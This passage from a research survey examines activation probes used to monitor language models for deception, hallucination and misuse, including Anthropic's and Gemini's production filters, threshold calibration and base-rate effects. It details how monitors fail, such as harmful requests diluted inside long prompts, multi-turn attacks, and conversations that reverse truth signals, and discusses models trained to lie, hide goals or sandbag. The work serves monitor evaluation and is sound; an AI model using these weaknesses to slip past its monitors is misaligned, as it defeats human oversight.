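This makes the success of the search harder to interpret. Even if the role-play labels were random, about half of the useful components would get a weight with the right sign, and a search guided by labels from the test domain could pick those out. A probe could therefore transfer well after such a search even if the training data defined the wrong target. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

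### Choosing components by their descriptions

A method that uses nothing from the test domains gives better evidence that the role-play data contains a transferable signal. For each of the 100 components, Yoo and Skapars showed the language model GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low ratings to contrasts that were mainly in wording.

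No component received more than 6. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that received a 6 in each of two runs, and trained a probe on the role-play data using only those. Its AUROC was 0.881 on the report data and 0.662 on sandbagging. This closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search on the report data, but only 25% on sandbagging. The probe did better on both than probes that used the 19 highest-variance components or the 81 rejected components.

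Some descriptions make the transfer easy to understand. The search chose component 62 for both the report data and sandbagging, and this component contrasts denial and deflection with specific detail. The search also chose component 9 for both, but GPT-5-mini described it as medical and sick-leave language versus talk about projects, with a rating of 3. Either that description is incomplete or the component helped by chance.

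On the report data, the original probe failed largely because it used the wrong direction. Why it failed on sandbagging is less clear, because most of the gap remained without labels from that domain. Both results come from one layer of one model and a training set with only 59 honest replies. Yoo and Skapars also didn't change the components while the model was running, so they can't show that the model uses them as described.

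### When the training data define the wrong target

Probes for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements that a model generates) are a clearer case of a wrong target. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using datasets that supply both factual and hallucinated answers. The models therefore read the answers rather than writing them. A simple linear probe at the best layer had a mean AUROC of 0.952.

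The paper attributes most of this to the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer, δ = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀. Using δ alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, while removing it from the activations reduced detection to chance. The second result is weaker evidence because removing δ makes the two averages equal, which leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to learn, however the information is arranged.

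Lee and colleagues used 817 examples with Qwen 2.5 7B to test whether δ also detects a model's own hallucinations, as monitoring requires. The direction separated true from false in the kind of supplied answers it was learned from, but did no better than chance on answers the model had generated itself (AUROC 0.477). It was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated true from false among the generated answers (cosine −0.095). The test was a small pilot and covered only δ, not the complete probe.

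The directions from the three datasets were also nearly perpendicular to each other, with a cosine of about 0.12. Lee and colleagues suggest that different types of hallucination have different directions. They ruled out answer length as the explanation, but other differences between the datasets could also explain it.

Ying and colleagues argue that models contain both general and specialised truth directions. Their probes transferred poorly between many pairs of domains, but a single probe trained on all the domains did well. This suggests that varied training data can help a probe find a general direction, as it did when von Klinski and colleagues added true answers that break an instruction to the training data. But the single probe had trained on every domain it was tested on, so its success doesn't guarantee that it would work on a new one.

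Ying and colleagues could also predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the new domain (*R*² = 0.98). This prediction is of little use to an operator who has no labels from the new domain, but it supports the view that transfer fails when the two domains require different directions.

Instructions can change the truth directions even when the statements stay the same. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that instructing a model to evaluate whether a statement is correct substantially changed the truth directions and how well probes transferred. A probe trained under one set of instructions may therefore fail after an operator rewrites the system prompt.

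### How much the layer matters

Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of layer hardly affected their probes. In the speech detector by Beheshti and colleagues, the worst set of layers produced more than five times the error of the best set. These results are compatible because Natarajan and colleagues compared only three layers in the middle and upper part of the network, while the worst set in the speech study combined the first two layers with the last two.

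The share of variance due to differences between layers depends strongly on the range of layers tested. Suppose probes on three middle layers have average AUROCs of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74, and differences between training instructions add a variance of 0.0075. The variance between layers is then 0.00027, or 3% of the total. Adding three early layers with an AUROC of 0.50 raises the variance between layers to 0.0122, or 62% of the total if nothing else changes. The middle layers perform as well as before, and for someone choosing among them, the training instructions still matter more than the layer.

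Other studies of language models have also found that probes tend to work best on middle layers. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested nine language models on 24 text-classification tasks and found that accuracy was highest 50–70% of the way through the network. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) compared five depths and found that the best depth varied by model and task, but that intermediate layers were consistently among the most informative. Poulis and colleagues report that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. A layer chosen using simple facts may therefore be too early for a probe meant to detect lies about a long calculation.

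The gain from a better layer can be small, however. In tests by Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, probing a layer's output at 60% depth instead of the model's final output changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points. Probing just before that layer's feedforward network, where the model rescales each token's activation to a standard size, raised accuracy by 2.4 points on average compared with the final output. The rescaling may help because a few tokens with very large activations can otherwise dominate the average over a text.

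### Deep layers and unfamiliar images

Evidence from image models suggests that deep layers become less useful as data becomes less familiar. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, using 11 image collections. Probes on the last layers did well when the images were similar to those in pretraining. As the images became less similar, probes on the deeper layers became less accurate than those on the middle layers. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on a collection, the last layers were best again.

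They conclude that the main cause is distribution shift, meaning the difference between the pretraining data and the data the probe works on. Their experiment doesn't fully establish this. They didn't measure the shift directly but ranked the collections by how well the fine-tuned network did on them, which also depends on how hard the task is. Fine-tuning also trains the last layers to predict the same labels that the probe predicts, so it should improve those layers whatever the original problem was.

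The later study by Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues includes a better test, with 15 vision models. The researchers trained probes on clean images and tested them on the same kinds of image with added noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. The best layer to probe was earlier when the corruption was more severe. Because the task stayed the same, its difficulty can't explain this result as easily. But across all combinations of model and image collection, the best place to probe was most often inside the final layer, so deep layers are not always a poor choice. The researchers describe their findings on transfer as observational rather than causal.

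The two experiments also test different kinds of failure. In the first, the researchers trained a new probe for every collection, so a poor result means the layer lacked accessible information. In the corruption test, the probe stayed the same while the data changed, which is closer to how a deployed monitor operates. The later study's language-model experiments used a newly trained probe for each task, so they don't show whether earlier layers also transfer better when prompts or types of deception change.

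### Harmful requests in audio-language models

Audio-language models feed an audio encoder's output into a language model, which writes a reply. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of the language model in six such systems. Each probe classified the activation at the last input token as coming from either a harmful spoken request that the system had answered unsafely or a harmless request that it had answered safely. The researchers tested the probes on examples held out from training.

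The probes separated the two classes increasingly well in the middle and late layers. Liao and colleagues also estimated each layer's tendency to refuse. They converted the layer's activations into next-token probabilities and added up those for words that typically begin a refusal. This estimate stayed close to zero, even in late layers. They conclude that the systems retain information about the risk but do not turn it into a refusal.

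The low refusal scores are partly expected, since the researchers selected harmful requests that the systems did answer. They also averaged the scores over the whole reply, although the words that begin a refusal usually appear only at the start. The rise in probe performance is more informative, but it doesn't show that the probes recognise harm, because they could be using differences in recording style or sentence structure between the harmful and harmless requests.

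The curve shows that the depth at which a probe is useful depends on what it is meant to detect. The language model's layers make information related to harmful requests easier to extract, but *Spooftral*, which tested a system from the same family as one of these six, found that the language model's layers weakened the traces of speech synthesis. An operator who wanted to detect both would probably need probes at different depths.

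Some indirect evidence suggests that the signal transfers. Liao and colleagues used a small nonlinear probe at a middle layer to decide when to activate extra safety components in later layers. They left one of three collections of harmful requests out of training and tested the defence on it. On one system, activating the components for every request protected about as well as letting the probe decide, but it raised the refusal rate on new harmless requests by 21.9 percentage points instead of 5.3. The probe must therefore have recognised many unfamiliar requests as harmless.

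### Combining layers

A monitor can use more than one layer. The FIBS probes by Hollinsworth and colleagues either averaged the scores of separate probes, joined the layers' activations into one vector, or used attention, which gives each layer a weight that depends on the text being classified. Joining the activations lets a probe combine entries from different layers but requires more weights. The designs scored within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models, but they also used different tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining layers.

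Lee and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same activations, for three models and three datasets:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Best single layer | 0.952 |
| Average of probes on all layers | 0.944 |
| Average of probes on five selected layers | 0.954 |
| Attention across all layers | 0.928 |

They selected the five layers by cross-validation within the training data, and these were usually adjacent. Averaging over them was slightly better than using the best single layer and didn't require knowing in advance which layer was best. The middle layer, which requires no selection, came within 0.013 of the best result. Averaging over all layers did worse than averaging over the selected ones, presumably because it includes weak probes.

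The attention method in the table is CLAP (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025, *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*). It compresses each layer's activation to 128 numbers and passes the resulting sequence through a small transformer. Suresh and colleagues trained it on answers that the models generated themselves, so Lee and colleagues' test was outside the setting it was designed for.

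Lee and colleagues made no comparisons on a new domain. Suresh and colleagues tested transfer with 20 pairings of training and test data drawn from five sets of factual questions. Depending on the model, CLAP's average AUROC was 0.9–6.3% higher than that of a probe on the last layer. Compared with a probe on the layer that had done best on familiar data, CLAP's average AUROC ranged from 1.6% lower to 3.6% higher.

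Despite these relative gains, transfer could still be poor. On one of the five models, Llama 7B, probes with access to every layer, through joined layers or attention, had AUROCs of 0.82–0.87 on general-knowledge questions like those in their training data. On questions about which country a city is in, the same probes scored only 0.53–0.58, close to chance.

Averaging over a block of layers may at least make a design easier to reuse on another model. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) averages scores across layers to detect malicious prompts in text and images. Each layer's score is the share of malicious examples among the most similar training activations. The researchers chose a range of relative depths on two models and applied it to a third, Gemma 4 E2B, using training activations from that model. The F1 score on text was 0.62 with the old threshold and 0.79 after they recalibrated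 only the threshold.

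## Misuse filters, thresholds and false alarms

Misuse detection is the most developed practical use of probes. Anthropic has tested a probe on a month of real traffic, and research at Google DeepMind has informed probes that now run in Gemini.

One reason is that misuse is easier to label than deception. The label describes the exchange between user and model, so a person can usually judge it from the text without knowing what the model believes. Developers can also generate large numbers of examples. Anthropic generated training data for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) from written rules about what its models may help with, which allow college chemistry homework, for example, but not making chemical weapons. Finally, a misuse probe doesn't have to make the final decision. If it passes suspicious exchanges to a slower and more accurate classifier, most of its false alarms use some extra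 compute but don't affect the user.

### Anthropic's two-stage filter

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It applies a linear probe to the activations of all the model's layers at every token. On a network with 46 layers and 4,096 activation entries per layer, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

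The probe has to judge an exchange while the model is still writing, but the training labels describe the whole exchange. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to flag those openings too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw scores over the last 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score *z_t* at each token *t*, and multiply the loss at that token by

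*w_t* = exp(*z_t*) / Σ exp(*z_k*),

where the sum runs over all the tokens *k* in the exchange. In a harmful exchange, an opening with low scores barely affects training. In a harmless exchange, any stretch with high scores counts heavily, which discourages false alarms.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts to get around the model's safeguards. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against the probe, making it almost as good as a classifier fine-tuned from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers always did worse. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which suggests that it partly responded to the subject matter.

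Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes on exchanges above a threshold. The Haiku classifier then scores these, and the system decides using

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).

The table compares this system with three that don't use probes. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

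| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities found by testers | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

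The saving in compute is the clearest result. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system used about an eighth as much compute as the two-stage system without a probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the company's first classifiers.

The evidence that the probe makes the system more secure is weaker. If the new system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage system without a probe, testers would still have had a 48% chance of finding at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries.

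The new system flagged 0.05% of all queries during a month-long trial on live traffic. Since nearly all of that traffic was presumably harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. But nobody labelled the traffic, so the trial couldn't measure how much misuse the system missed. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from its first classifiers, which refused 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073%, and both of the other systems without probes refused less than the new one.

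### Long prompts in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, a harder target because legitimate security work often resembles an attack. The probes read a single middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify only the user's input. They were trained on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, and tested on other kinds of input, including prompts of up to a million tokens made up mostly of computer code.

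| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
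| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 20.9% | 9.8% |
| Highest-scoring window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The linear probe caught 86% of short attacks but less than 1% of long ones. A 50-token request hidden in 900,000 tokens of code makes up less than 0.006% of the average across tokens. An attention probe can give important tokens more weight, but here the ordinary tokens still outweighed them.

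A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but every additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. The FIBS deception probes have a similar problem in agent runs with many steps.

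Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise. Their selected probe takes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

score = max_*t* [ Σ *α_j* *v_j* / Σ *α_j* ],

where *v_j* is the score of token *j*, *α_j* is its attention weight, and both sums run over the ten tokens ending at *t*. A short harmful passage can still stand out, but a single odd token has less influence. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

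With the new design, the selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, perhaps partly because its training data contained only 41 such conversations. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor halved the misses but flagged nearly a fifth of harmless security conversations. Deliberate attempts to evade a filter can lower detection further.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. Their system accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one and sends the rest to the language model. Error was lowest when the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that such a system can do better than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. (A cost that low requires sending Flash closer to 2% of prompts, unless those prompts are unusually short.)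 The language model can't correct a false alarm that scores above the upper threshold, whereas Anthropic's system has its second classifier check every exchange before refusing it.

### Results on different datasets

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied the broader category of interactions that could lead to significant harm, including requests for medical advice. They trained probes at layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets, most of which contained human-written text.

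The best probes had a mean AUROC of about 0.92, comparable to medium-sized language models that needed roughly a million times as much compute. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could serve as the only monitor where false alarms directly affect users.

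Some errors occurred because the probe relied on single words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency". Further training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language model.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested a two-stage system, which passed the cases closest to the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two scores. Some combinations matched the language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute. However, half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the median was near the boundary between the two classes. In real traffic the median case would be harmless, and they advise against using this rule in deployment.

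Results also vary when researchers train a new probe for each dataset. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained six-layer networks on the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token:

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, plain requests only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| BeaverTails | 84.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.5% |

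(Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. AEGIS 2.0 is a dataset, not the study of audio-language models with a similar name.)

The model, layer and type of probe are the same in all three rows, so the difference of about 16 points comes from the data. WildJailbreak labels requests, for example, while BeaverTails labels answers. A developer who tested only on WildJailbreak would have greatly overestimated the method. The scores also don't measure transfer to other datasets, because Khatri and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same dataset. They didn't try earlier layers, which often work better. They conclude that safety information is linearly separable in the model, but their six-layer probe can't show this because it can also learn nonlinear patterns.

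### Thresholds in a new setting

AUROC and EER overstate how well a monitor will work in deployment because neither tests a threshold chosen in advance. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) reports on a speech deepfake detector with an EER of 0.21% on data like its training data and 11.2% on the In-the-Wild dataset. But with the threshold set on the familiar data, the detector rejected 78.7% of the real speech in In-the-Wild, while missing almost no fakes.

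Adjusting the threshold without labels is risky. The same paper tested a method that treats the detector's own predictions as correct and recalibrates the scores to fit them. This cut the average of the two error rates by 38% on In-the-Wild. On the ASVspoof 2021 deepfakes, where 96% of recordings are fake, it raised the average to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The traffic that misuse filters check is even more unbalanced, but there almost all of it is harmless.

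Language-model probes have the same problem. Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged at most 0.1% of harmless validation examples. On new data, their detector flagged 6% of harmless texts with Gemma 3 and 11% of harmless images with Phi-3.5. Sometimes the threshold is the main fault. In another test on images with Phi-3.5, which reused settings chosen jointly for two models, recalibrating only the threshold raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.99.

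Text-based monitors can also raise false alarms when their thresholds are applied to new data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a monitor that compares texts for similarity. Thresholds that produced no alarms on 192 harmless calibration cases flagged 7.8% of new harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from another.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that developers often calibrate on carefully selected prompts, which can differ greatly from real conversations. The difference can be favourable, as when Anthropic's single classifier for whole exchanges flagged 0.1% of WildChat but only 0.038% of production queries.

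Calibration also requires many harmless examples. Suppose an operator sets the threshold just above the highest score among *n* independent harmless examples. If the true false-positive rate at that threshold were *α*, the chance of seeing no false alarms among them would be (1 − *α*)^*n*. Getting this chance below 5% takes 29 examples if *α* is 10%, 59 if it is 5%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) applies this reasoning to probes on AI agents. One of its datasets had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few by this standard to show that the false-positive rate was even below 10%.

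Even with enough calibration examples, a threshold can produce too many false alarms if the traffic changes. On another dataset in that paper, a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 14 of 75, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of so many false alarms would have been only about 0.2%.

Operators also have to decide how to trade misses against false alarms. Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight they used later. With the lower weight, their selected design flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.7% with the later weight. But it missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%, and 10.0% of long attacks instead of 3.0%.

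### Why most alarms can be false

Even a threshold that works as intended can produce mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and a probe catches 80% of these at a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 80 correct alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. In general,

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

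where *π* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.008%.

This problem is easy to miss in benchmarks because harmful examples are far more common in them than in real traffic. If half of the WildJailbreak test prompts were harmful, the precision and recall reported by Khatri and colleagues would imply a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. In the example above, their probe would then catch 98 or 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges but raise about 3,000 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

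Some evaluations focus on low false-positive rates, but the rates are not always low enough. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) measures only the part of the ROC curve where the false-positive rate is at most 10%. This is more informative than the full AUROC, but at 10% a monitor would still raise about 100,000 false alarms per million exchanges.

A second classifier can greatly improve precision. The table assumes that it catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives.

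| Probe | Second classifier | Exchanges passed on | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 1% false positives | None | – | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 80% recall, 1% false positives | Flags 1% of the harmless exchanges it receives | 10,079 | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| 80% recall, 1% false positives | Flags 10% of them | 10,079 | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| 95% recall, 5.5% false positives | Flags 1% of them | 55,090 | 86 | 550 | 13% |

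The second classifier can't catch the harmful exchanges that the probe misses. Lowering the probe's threshold, as in the last row, lets the system catch more of them, but uses more compute and produces more false alarms.

The result also depends heavily on whether the two classifiers make the same mistakes. The second classifier receives only exchanges that the probe flagged, so its false-positive rate on the harmless ones may be much higher than on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. This is encouraging, but they measured it on attempted attacks. It shows that the probe and the classifier may miss different attacks, but doesn't establish that they raise false alarms on different harmless exchanges.

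Their complete system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million. If 100 of those million queries were harmful and the system caught them all, 400 of the 500 refusals would still be mistakes.

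## How far the comparison with speech holds

The argument from speech detectors to language-model monitors has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Both kinds of detector attach a small classifier to a large pretrained transformer.
2. Developers train both on narrow sets of labelled examples.
3. Speech detectors built this way often fail on new data.
4. Operators should therefore presume that language-model probes are fragile until tests on new data show otherwise.

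This is an argument from analogy, so its strength depends on whether the two fields share the features that make speech detectors fail.

### Testing the premises

The classifiers are small in both fields. The speech detector by Beheshti and colleagues and the axial probe by Hollinsworth and colleagues each have less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the network whose activations they use. But the shared training procedure matters more than the shared architecture. Speech classifiers failed when they relied on cues such as silence or compression, which separated the training examples but didn't indicate synthetic speech in other data. This mechanism isn't specific to sound, and a probe on a language model will rely on the wording of an instruction for the same reason.

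The premise about narrow training data fits some language-model probes better than others. Beheshti and colleagues trained on 25,380 recordings from one collection of studio speech, and Natarajan and colleagues trained each probe on only about 200 factual statements. The FIBS dataset is much broader, but it is still narrow in that it contains few lies that models told unprompted. Models wrote 122,006 of its replies, mostly under instructions that the researchers left out of the transcripts.

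Speech detectors often fail on new data, but how badly depends on their design, including which layers they use. This supports assuming that a detector is fragile unless good test results show otherwise.

Language-model research already provides direct evidence of the same pattern. Natarajan and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect on most datasets when trained and tested on the same one, but the standard probe did much worse on datasets it had not been trained on. The speech evidence is still useful because it shows large failures where the labels are reliable. A deception probe may appear to do badly because the labels are wrong, but wrong labels can't explain why a speech detector misses a quarter of the fakes.

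### Labels that depend on belief

Tests on new data are needed, but they are hard to build for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception (systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome).

One obstacle is that misleading behaviour need not involve any aim to change what someone believes. Smith and colleagues compare models with animals. A stick insect misleads predators merely by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player, however, bluffs because of the effect on an opponent's beliefs. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker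 player. A single transcript can't show which it resembles, so researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the other party seems to believe.

Another obstacle is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers often ask a model a question under neutral conditions and treat a contradictory answer elsewhere as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different model. By this method, its later claim to be Qwen would count as a lie. But Gemini kept to this identity under ordinary questioning, and gave it up only when shown convincing evidence or given prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself, which would make the claim honest.

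Hollinsworth and colleagues used neutral questioning in their test with misleading answer keys, and after seeing a key, a model might likewise come to believe that its first answer was wrong. Their follow-up question, whether the model would have given the same answer without the key, partly avoids this problem. If the key changed the model's answer, "Yes" is false even if the model now believes the key.

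Cooney and colleagues point out that the problem is partly circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies they can already expose by other means. Cooney and colleagues used the model's written reasoning to expose them. Smith and colleagues warn that a detector tested on such examples may recognise only deception that the model has put into words, which a text monitor could catch anyway.

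Speech researchers can include the hardest fakes in a test set, because an engineer can synthesise a clip that no existing detector recognises and still label it correctly. With deception by language models, the hardest cases are the ones that researchers are least able to label. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet show that probes work on these cases, though they don't predict that probes will fail.

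### Properties of inputs and states of the model

A recording has the same label whichever encoder the probe uses, but when a language model denies having a hidden goal, the label depends on the model as well as the words, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another.

Researchers can reuse a speech test set with any encoder, and an operator can switch encoders if one proves unsuitable. A probe for a language model's hidden beliefs, however, has to use that model's activations, even if they are poorly suited to the task.

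This dependence on the model can also be an advantage. A deception probe reads the activations of the network that produces the false statement, so it might detect something that helps cause the statement. A probe on a speech encoder can only use traces left in the audio, because the encoder doesn't produce the fake speech.

A deception probe will work on new forms of deception only if the different forms have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves. Its search may often produce discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another, although no part of the program represents that tactic. They consider this exact mechanism unlikely in language models, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behaviour doesn't require a regular internal signal.

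Another difference is that developers may keep updating a language model after training a probe on it, whereas a frozen speech encoder stays the same. An update can change the activations so that the old probe no longer fits. It can also change what the model believes, which makes the old labels wrong. Cooney and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues both trained new probes for every model they had given a hidden behaviour, so their results don't show how well an existing probe would work after an update.

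Retraining a probe is easier with contextual falsehoods, since the transcript alone determines their labels. A developer can run the same transcripts through the updated model and fit a new probe. But retraining may not be enough. Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe did worse on models trained to lie than on models instructed to lie, even though they had retrained it for each model.

### Conversations that change the signal

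A speech encoder processes each recording separately and all at once, whereas a language model processes text from left to right, so its activations for the same question depend on the conversation so far. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how this dependence affects linear probes for factual truth.

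They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and trained a probe on the activations at the answer. To measure how well the probe separated true from false answers, they computed

margin = Σ [ *φ*(*q*, *a*⁺) − *φ*(*q*, *a*⁻) ],

where *φ* is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, *a*⁺ is the true answer to question *q*, and *a*⁻ is the false one. A negative margin means that false answers generally score as more factual than true ones.

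The margin turned negative after a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two reversed answers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, which made the probe robust to this trick. They then replayed two longer conversations to the model, one about whether it is conscious and one in which it makes mystical claims about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive on general science questions but became negative again on questions about each conversation's topic. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

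The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could reliably detect factuality, and continued through the later layers. Choosing a different layer would not have prevented it.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the change to role-play. When they replayed an argument in which two copies of a model debated whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was taking. It changed far less after the model had written a science-fiction story, where the pretence was explicit. The experiments covered only a few conversations and used simple probes, so training the probes on more varied data might help. But a deception probe that passes tests on short prompts could still fail to flag false statements late in a long conversation.

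Deception probes have improved with larger language models and more training data, which gives some reason for optimism. A linear probe also did better on In-the-Wild with larger versions of XLS-R, so language models do not clearly differ from speech encoders in this respect. Conversations may also affect larger models more. Lampinen and colleagues found little change in a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, more at 12 billion and the most at 27 billion. Using a larger model might therefore make a probe more accurate on short prompts but less accurate in long conversations.

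### Four hard cases

Detecting misuse should resemble the speech case more than detecting deception does, because whether a user is seeking harmful help depends mainly on the text, not on the model's beliefs. Four difficult cases test this claim.

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for a postcard message, and the model writes "Greetings from Australia's capital". This is not misuse, but whether it is a knowing falsehood depends on whether the model is asserting the claim and whether it believes it. When Hollinsworth and colleagues had a language model check their labels, they told it that accurately reporting someone's false claim is truthful, while repeating it as fact is not. They also asked whether the reply asserts anything that "a knowledgeable reader in the assistant's position would represent as false". This makes the label a property of the text,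 as in speech, by replacing the model's belief with a reader's knowledge. That belief and that knowledge can differ if a long conversation has changed how the model represents the claim.

Role-play seldom changes the misuse label, because working instructions for a weapon are dangerous whether the user asks for them directly or as dialogue for a novel. Deception in role-play is harder to judge. In one example from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security incident from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but also described its own posture and tone of voice, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. When they asked it who would most likely write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

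One could count everything a model says in a role as knowingly false, or treat fiction as neither true nor false. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a third convention, under which playing a role never makes a false assertion truthful. The same alarm from a probe can therefore be correct under one convention and false under another. This matters because, as Natarajan and colleagues note, earlier probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play.

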